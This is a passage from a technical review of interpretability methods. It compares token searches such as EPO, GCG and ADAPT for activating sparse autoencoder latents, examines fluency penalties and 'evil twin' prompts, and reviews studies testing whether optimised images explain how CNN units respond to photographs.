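Thompson and colleagues left sparse autoencoder latents to later work. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on 205 such latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, chosen by hand to cover different kinds, from single words to writing styles. For each latent, they compared EPO's best prompt with the maximally activating examples from a training collection, counting only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO gave the higher activation for 95.1% of the latents.

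Some of the optimised prompts corrected a public database's misleading description of one latent. The description had misled GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, when Graham and colleagues asked it to write an activating prompt. Prompts optimised with EPO and its variants showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". The real examples for another latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts that named famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

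The limits on cross-entropy affect the comparison between methods. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the earlier token search from which EPO was developed, has no fluency penalty, and most of its results fell outside the allowed range. GCG beat the real examples for only 68.8% of latents, and EPO beat GCG for 92.4%. *ADAPT* compared the methods on 486 Gemma latents without considering fluency, and GCG beat EPO for 63.2% of them. GCG had another advantage in that test, because its six prompts developed independently while EPO's six competed and tended to become versions of one another.

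Cross-entropy is a reasonable measure of readability within limits. On a sample of texts, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and human ratings of fluency. They set a lower limit because very low values often come from repeating one word, and they warn that the measure also favours generic sentences. Their upper limit of 9 is generous. By Thompson and colleagues' figures for the Pile, it is almost five standard deviations above the average, although the two studies used different models and text lengths.

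Graham and colleagues also developed a variant of EPO that uses a second language model. Every 15 steps, this model rewrites all the tokens except the quarter that activate the latent most and some others chosen at random. The variant reached a higher activation than plain EPO for 60% of latents and a lower one for 37%. The second model is a strong prior, so the tokens it adds are weaker evidence about the latent than those the search kept for their activation.

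### A direct test of the penalty

*ADAPT* asks whether a fluency penalty helps at all with latents, either by steering the search away from poor local maxima or by making the results easier to interpret.

To test the first, the researchers added the penalty to GCG with λ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. They used 50 latents from the last three layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include many that were difficult for GCG. Higher values of λ lowered the activation across the whole set, so the penalty did not appear to help the search escape.

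To test the second, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for these 50 latents and for 10 more on which optimised prompts had beaten the best real example. For each latent they saw a written explanation, real examples and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with λ = 1, and ADAPT, the search method that the paper introduces. They rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the real examples).

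The penalty did not significantly change the ratings. Without it, activation correlated with rating at 0.645, and prompts that activated a latent more than any real example were nearly always easy to interpret. For these latents, finding a stronger prompt seems to have mattered more than finding a natural one. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's α = 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

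The result is weaker evidence against fluency penalties in general. The raters saw the explanation first, so they judged whether a prompt fitted a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt. They could not give a 5 to a prompt that revealed something missing from the real examples. On difficult latents, both versions of GCG may have failed to find the pattern, in which case no penalty could have made it visible.

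The effect of setting λ = 1 also depends on how large the latent's activations are. Suppose gibberish has a cross-entropy of 12 and readable text has one of 4. The penalty then gives the readable prompt an advantage of 8. For a latent whose usual maximum is 10, this would nearly always decide the result, but for one whose maximum is 200, it would matter only when the two prompts' activations differed by less than 4% of that maximum. The difficult latents came from the last layers, where activations are typically much higher. *ADAPT* doesn't report the cross-entropy of the rated prompts, so the penalty may have been too weak to make them noticeably more fluent.

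### The delayed penalty in ADAPT

The ADAPT method has a fluency penalty of its own, which it introduces gradually. At step i, a prompt t with mean cross-entropy CE(t) has the score

f(t) − λ_i · max(0, CE(t) − τ), with λ_i = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(i − i_mid))).

The threshold τ leaves sufficiently fluent text unpenalised, much as Szokalski and Modrzejewski's range penalty ignores normal values. The weight λ_i rises from near zero to λ_max, which was 3 in the experiments. With s = 0.5 and the midpoint i_mid at step 12, it would be 0.01 at the first step, 1.5 at the twelfth and almost 3 at the twenty-fifth. This schedule lets ADAPT find a strong pattern early in the search, and then penalises improbable text around it. Nguyen and colleagues did the opposite with images, relaxing the smoothing as the search went on.

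ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the 486 latents, and the raters found its prompts significantly easier to interpret. The two methods differ in several ways, so this does not show that the delayed penalty helped. One difference closely related to fluency is that ADAPT builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and about half of its later steps draw replacements from the model's predictions.

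In a separate test, GCG reached a higher activation when it started from a prompt written by the language model than when it started from random tokens in 62% of cases, though the test used only one prompt of each kind. Natural text may therefore help as a starting point even when a fluency term in the objective doesn't. It can also bias a search towards fluent text when the search is described as having no fluency penalty. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's starting images had a similar hidden influence.

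### When natural wording changes the effect

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, directly measured how much a fluency penalty changes what a prompt does. They optimised prompts to reproduce a model's behaviour rather than to activate one unit. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, an ordinary prompt such as "Describe the star formation process", collected 100 answers, and searched for a different prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They then measured the KL divergence between the distributions of answers to the two prompts.

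The best prompts were mostly unreadable. For star formation, the search found a string of fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same answers, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The recognisable paraphrase was therefore further from the original prompt in its effect.

Adding a fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens, but over 100 target prompts the version without the penalty was closer to the target 70% of the time. Both versions started from GPT-4's suggestions, but often from different ones, so individual comparisons are unreliable. In two cases where they started from the same suggestion, the penalty raised the divergence from the target from 0.9 to 1.7 for a prompt about a customer who had received the wrong item, and from 23.9 to 26.7 for a sentence about eating healthier. The prompts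 found with the penalty still beat GPT-4's suggestions for 81% of targets.

The strange tokens also affected the model's answers. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the answers generally changed more for optimised prompts than for ordinary ones. A penalty that removes such tokens can therefore remove something the model was using.

A hard constraint on the vocabulary caused less harm. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, leaving only those that appeared in a collection of English text. The resulting prompts had fewer special characters and were at least as close to their targets as those from the unrestricted search. They were still gibberish, though made of familiar word fragments.

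A fluency penalty does not always interfere with the main objective. The term that Melamed and colleagues used came from Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, who searched for prompts that made GPT-2 classify texts more accurately:

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Cross-entropy without | Cross-entropy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
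| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Product reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.0 | 10.1 |

Part of the improvement may come from selection, since Shi and colleagues report the best of five penalty weights. A penalty may also keep a classification prompt from overfitting the training examples, which matters because the prompt has to work on texts that weren't used in the search. Maximising one unit's activation has no such requirement.

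Even with the penalty, the prompts were on average far from normal English. One of the more readable ones was the name of the director Kubrick followed by "The Shining". With this prompt, GPT-2 classified film reviews with 87.5% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.6% it reached with a gibberish prompt. A reader can see that the prompt is about films, but not why it helps GPT-2 classify reviews as positive or negative.

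### Why sparse latents may need less of a penalty

Some of the difference between images and text comes from the input. Noise in an image can activate a unit strongly because many pixels each contribute a little, but in a 10-token prompt each token must contribute much more. The search is also limited to tokens in the network's vocabulary, although it can combine them in ways that never appeared in the training data.

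The rest of the difference may come from the latents. Training makes each latent zero for most inputs, so a weak match that would add to an ordinary neuron's activation has no effect on a latent. For example, suppose ten unrelated tokens each contribute 0.4, and a latent outputs zero unless the total exceeds 5. The tokens add 4 to a linear neuron but leave the latent at zero. A single relevant token that contributes 8 activates both. The threshold therefore removes some of the noise that a fluency penalty would otherwise have to remove.

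This protection is limited, because once a relevant token has activated the latent, unrelated tokens may still increase its activation. Gemma's autoencoders also have more latents than the layer has dimensions, so the latents' directions overlap and text that suits one latent can weakly activate another. *ADAPT* predicts such interference mainly at low activations. The ratings fit this prediction, since strongly activating prompts were usually interpretable and weakly activating ones were less predictable.

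*ADAPT* also argues that a latent specifies what to activate more precisely than a desired output does. A model can produce the same answers through many internal computations, so a prompt that reproduces them, such as an evil twin, may not reveal how the original prompt worked. A latent allows fewer such computations, but different earlier parts of the network can still activate it, just as different channels activated the ResNet-50 unit for clocks and cauliflowers.

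In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's pictures, smoothness penalties helped raw channels but not latents, which gives some support to the idea that the type of unit matters. But *ADAPT* tests only latents, so its results can't show whether the penalty would have helped more with ordinary neurons. Running the same token search on neurons and latents from one layer, with λ scaled to each unit's normal activation, would help separate the effect of sparse training from the effect of using text.

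## Tests of whether regularised images explain the network

Raters can tell whether an optimised prompt or picture is clear, but a clear picture may still reveal little about how a network handles ordinary inputs. It might activate a unit through features that photographs of the same subject barely activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in *Don't trust your eyes* by tracing how a network processes optimised images.

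### Comparing activations layer by layer

They used the class units of GoogLeNet, because everyone agrees on what these units ought to respond to. If an optimised image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same channels on the way to the class score as photographs of cats do. In each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of pair:

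- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- an optimised image and a photograph of the same class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of activations have the same order from weakest to strongest and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because it uses only the order, an optimised image doesn't lose points merely for exciting the whole layer more strongly. They then rescaled the average correlations:

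score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_same, s_diff and s_opt are the averages for the three kinds of pair, in the order listed. The score is 1 if optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the optimised images resemble those photographs only as much as photographs of a different class do.

Geirhos and colleagues' test covered ten random ImageNet classes, with ten optimised images per class made by Olah and colleagues' method. They estimated that comparing every pair would take about 1,800 years of computing, partly because the largest layer has 802,816 activations, so they compared a sample.

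The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same pattern. The rise is partly inevitable, because maximising the class score requires the layers just before it to favour the class. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but they expected a match in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

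### What a low score means

The result raises a serious concern about the middle layers. If an optimised image of a cat activates the cat unit through middle-layer activations unlike those produced by photos of real cats, the ears and whiskers in the image are weak evidence about the features the network uses for real cats.

But the score can also be low for an image that contains plenty of information about its class. Suppose a layer gave these correlations:

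| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of cats | 0.30 |
| Photographs of a cat and a flower | 0.20 |
| Optimised cat and photograph of a cat | 0.20 |
| Optimised cat and photograph of a flower | 0.10 |

The score is 0 because it uses only the first three rows. Yet the optimised cat is closer to real cats than to real flowers by 0.10, the same margin as for a photograph of a cat, and is just less like photographs in general. Geirhos and colleagues don't report the comparison in the last row, so we can't tell from their results whether optimised images lack class information or only differ from photographs in general.

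Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images would also score low by repeating the comparisons between photographs with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only subjects that ImageNet lacks. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more alike than optimised images and photographs had been, except in the last few layers. The researchers infer that a simple change of dataset doesn't explain the optimised images' low score, though they allow that optimised images may differ from ImageNet far more than NINCO does.

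This control compares unfamiliar photographs only with one another, while the original test compares optimised images with photographs. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, an image could show a class quite well and still score low.

A score of 0 means little in a layer where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01, but layers just above that limit have the same problem.

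An image could score highly without being faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. An image of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the unit does not respond to the cow. The class images from *VITAL* would probably score well too, but only because they copy the activations of class photographs.

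The experiment also used only one network and one set of regularisers, so it doesn't show whether the regularisers caused the low score or whether images made without them would have scored lower.

### Why knowing the maximum is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone can alter a network so that its optimised images mislead while its ordinary behaviour barely changes. Their theorem applies to the more common case of a network that nobody has tampered with.

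The theorem treats a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and returns an activation from 0 to 1. It assumes a perfect search that returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. A person then uses the two images and their activations to predict the unit's activation for other images, by any rule they like.

A simple rule that doesn't use the pictures is to always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations. Its error is never more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that the unit belongs to a neural network.

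Two tiny networks with a single pixel x show why:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have an activation of 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so a search can return the same two pictures for both. At a pixel value of 0.5, one unit is silent and the other is fully active. Any single prediction for that value is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Both units reach their extremes at other pixel values too, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would remove these ties without changing the argument.)

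Geirhos and colleagues asked what else we would have to know about the unit to make reliable predictions:

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its activation, even roughly? | Can we tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
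| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Linear" here allows an added constant. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so the cases with a "yes" are of little practical use.

The failure for linear units with two inputs is surprising, since the optimised image of a linear unit can be a picture of its weights. A unit with activation x₁ and a unit with activation 1 − x₂ both give 1 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for the image (0, 1), although each ignores a different pixel. For the image (1, 1), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

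An L2 penalty would distinguish these two units. With λ = 1, the search returns (0.5, 0) for the first unit and (0, 0) for the second, because the penalty darkens any pixel that doesn't raise the activation. So a regulariser can add information about a unit if we already know that the unit is linear, but it helps much less for a general network. If x* is the best image for a penalty R, the activation of any other image x is at most a(x*) + λ[R(x) − R(x*)], but the search gives no lower limit.

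The theorem describes the worst case. A rule must fail for some unit and some image, but it need not fail for most units or most images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces such units. They also say that the argument extends to maximally activating examples, since two units can agree on their top ten photographs and differ on all the others. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

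### Faithfulness defined as activation

In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) define a faithful image as one that maximises the activation, so higher activation counts as greater faithfulness. Their score is the area under the curve of activation against search steps, over 250 steps.

The comparison covered five methods on seven convolutional networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet18. The networks were trained on ImageNet, then trained further on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Each method was run ten times. The target was the average of all activations in the last convolutional layer.

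| Method | What it does to the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise at every step | Best on five networks |
| No regulariser | Nothing beyond the gradient step | Best on two networks |
| Frequency penalties | L2 decay, an edge-preserving blur and clipping of weak pixels | Third overall |
| Transformations | Occasional small shifts and rotations | Fourth overall |
| Frequency penalties and transformations | Both of the above | Last |

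According to one sentence in the paper, the smoother images scored higher, but its charts and ranking show the reverse. Gathers and colleagues also tested versions of the networks they had trained to resist adversarial inputs, and found no significant difference in the scores.

The regularised methods rank low almost by definition, because penalties reduce activation and *IntActEval* measures only activation. By this measure, the static that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper could be more faithful than a photograph of one. Gathers and colleagues accept this consequence for photographs, calling them less faithful because they can't produce such large activations.

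The area under the curve is also larger when the activation rises faster. Suppose two searches raise the activation steadily from 0 to 10, one in 50 steps and the other in 200, and then hold it there. Over 250 steps the areas are 2,250 and 1,500, although the final images produce the same activation.

Gaussian noise may succeed partly because it raises contrast. In many networks, higher contrast produces larger activations whatever the image shows. The published formula adds fresh noise at every step and never removes any. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and nothing rescales the image, 250 additions would spread the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 8. Gathers and colleagues say they normalised the change made at each step, which may or may not prevent this build-up.

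They conclude that the networks probably learned to use noise as a feature. The scores are weak evidence for that, because a network can also respond to noise through weights that training never adjusted, as Melamed and colleagues proved for a simple case. The experiment is a good measure of how much each regulariser reduces activation, but it doesn't measure how well an image predicts the network's response to other inputs.

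### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

Experiments with people test such predictions directly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activate it least. These images were either optimised by Olah and colleagues' method or taken from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's range, would activate it strongly.

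The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. With no examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

So optimised images contain useful information. If participants either know the answer or guess, 82% accuracy means they know it in 64% of trials, and 92% means they know it in 84%.

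A second experiment, with another 23 people, compared ways of presenting the examples. With the same eighteen images as before, accuracy was 72% for optimised images and 91% for photographs. With only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, it fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked the channels at random or for their clear visualisations.

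The task favours photographs because participants had to choose between photographs. If a channel responds to dogs and most of its top photographs show dogs on grass, a participant can correctly pick the new photograph with grass in it without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but a correct prediction based on the grass would still leave the participant with the wrong idea about the channel.

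The two photographs also came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the choice as easy as possible. Accuracy would probably be lower for photographs with similar activations.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) made the shortcut harder to use. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, one with a 90 × 90 pixel square placed where it reduced the channel's activation most, and the other with the square placed where it reduced activation least. They chose the copy that would activate the channel more. Someone who thinks a dog channel responds to grass should now choose wrongly.

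This is a fair test of a claim in *Feature Visualization*, that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them. If that were right, optimised images should beat photographs on this task. The study used 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one type of example:

| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or with optimised images | 66–67% |
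| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without examples differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' low scores.

Two simple rules that ignore the channel worked almost as well as the examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. The optimised images improved on these rules by about four percentage points.

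Photographs no longer had the advantage over optimised images that they had in the earlier experiment, which suggests that part of that advantage came from matching whole scenes. But optimised images did not do better than photographs either, though they should have if they isolated causes. Accuracy also varied a lot between channels, and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. A few channels were easy, including one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. The fixed size of the squares also limits the test, since a square may cover only part of the feature that matters or several features at once.

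Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between the theorem and these results, in which people predicted activations better than chance. The theorem allows a person's guesses to fit a particular unit's behaviour, and only rules out knowing this in advance from the optimised image.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand, using data from a 2024 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. In that study, people again used optimised images to tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. For 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which for a linear unit would be zero. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36.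 The correlation was weaker over the whole search, and another measure of linearity showed almost none (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

### Separating the regulariser from the method

Both prediction experiments used Olah and colleagues' method with fixed settings, including the regulariser. The nine optimised images in the covering experiment also had the diversity term, which can add unrelated details. The results therefore show how useful the method is with those settings, but not how much of its weakness comes from the penalties. Without the penalties, the images might have been more faithful, or they might have been uninformative noise.

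Studies that compared regularisers don't settle the question. The user studies of MACO and *VITAL* changed several things at once, and *ADAPT*'s raters judged how clear the prompts were but didn't predict activations.

A more informative experiment would optimise images for the same units at several penalty weights, then ask different groups of people to predict the units' responses to real photographs. If accuracy rose with the penalty weight λ and then fell, the peak would show which weight best helps people understand the units. Running the layer-by-layer comparison on the same images would show whether middle-layer activations become more like those of photographs as accuracy improves. This test would also need the missing comparison with photographs of other classes, because a strong penalty could make every image more like a photograph without revealing more about the unit.

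### Forming hypotheses and checking them on real data

Defenders of optimised images can reply that the images don't have to serve as proof. For Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel, they only had to suggest that the channel might respond to flowers, which a live camera could then check. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using optimised images to explore but not to confirm, and combining them with other methods such as dataset examples.

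*Probing the Probes* shows why a separate check is worthwhile. It studies directions that researchers find by training a simple classifier to separate activations for images with and without some concept. For "horse", the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier. They then collected images without horses that it had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second classifier on those in place of the horse images. Over 148 concepts in ResNet50, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time, and the second kind, which had seen no examples of the concept, still reached 74%.

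The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" directions. A direction labelled "horse" may therefore partly represent things that often appear near horses. The researchers used optimised images, among other visualisations, to see what the directions represented. They then measured separately how well the directions matched their labels, for example by checking whether a direction responded to the part of a photograph that contains the object. They warn that people who train a classifier for a known concept tend to see that concept in the result, which is a good reason to test a direction by other means as well.

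Checking on real data protects against features that the regulariser added, since photographs containing them won't excite the unit, but not against features that it removed. In the earlier stripe example, total variation removed the fine stripes that the unit preferred. A researcher who tested photographs with broad stripes would see the unit respond and have no reason to try fine ones. Repeating the search with a different regulariser, or with none, would be an easy way to find what the first image left out.
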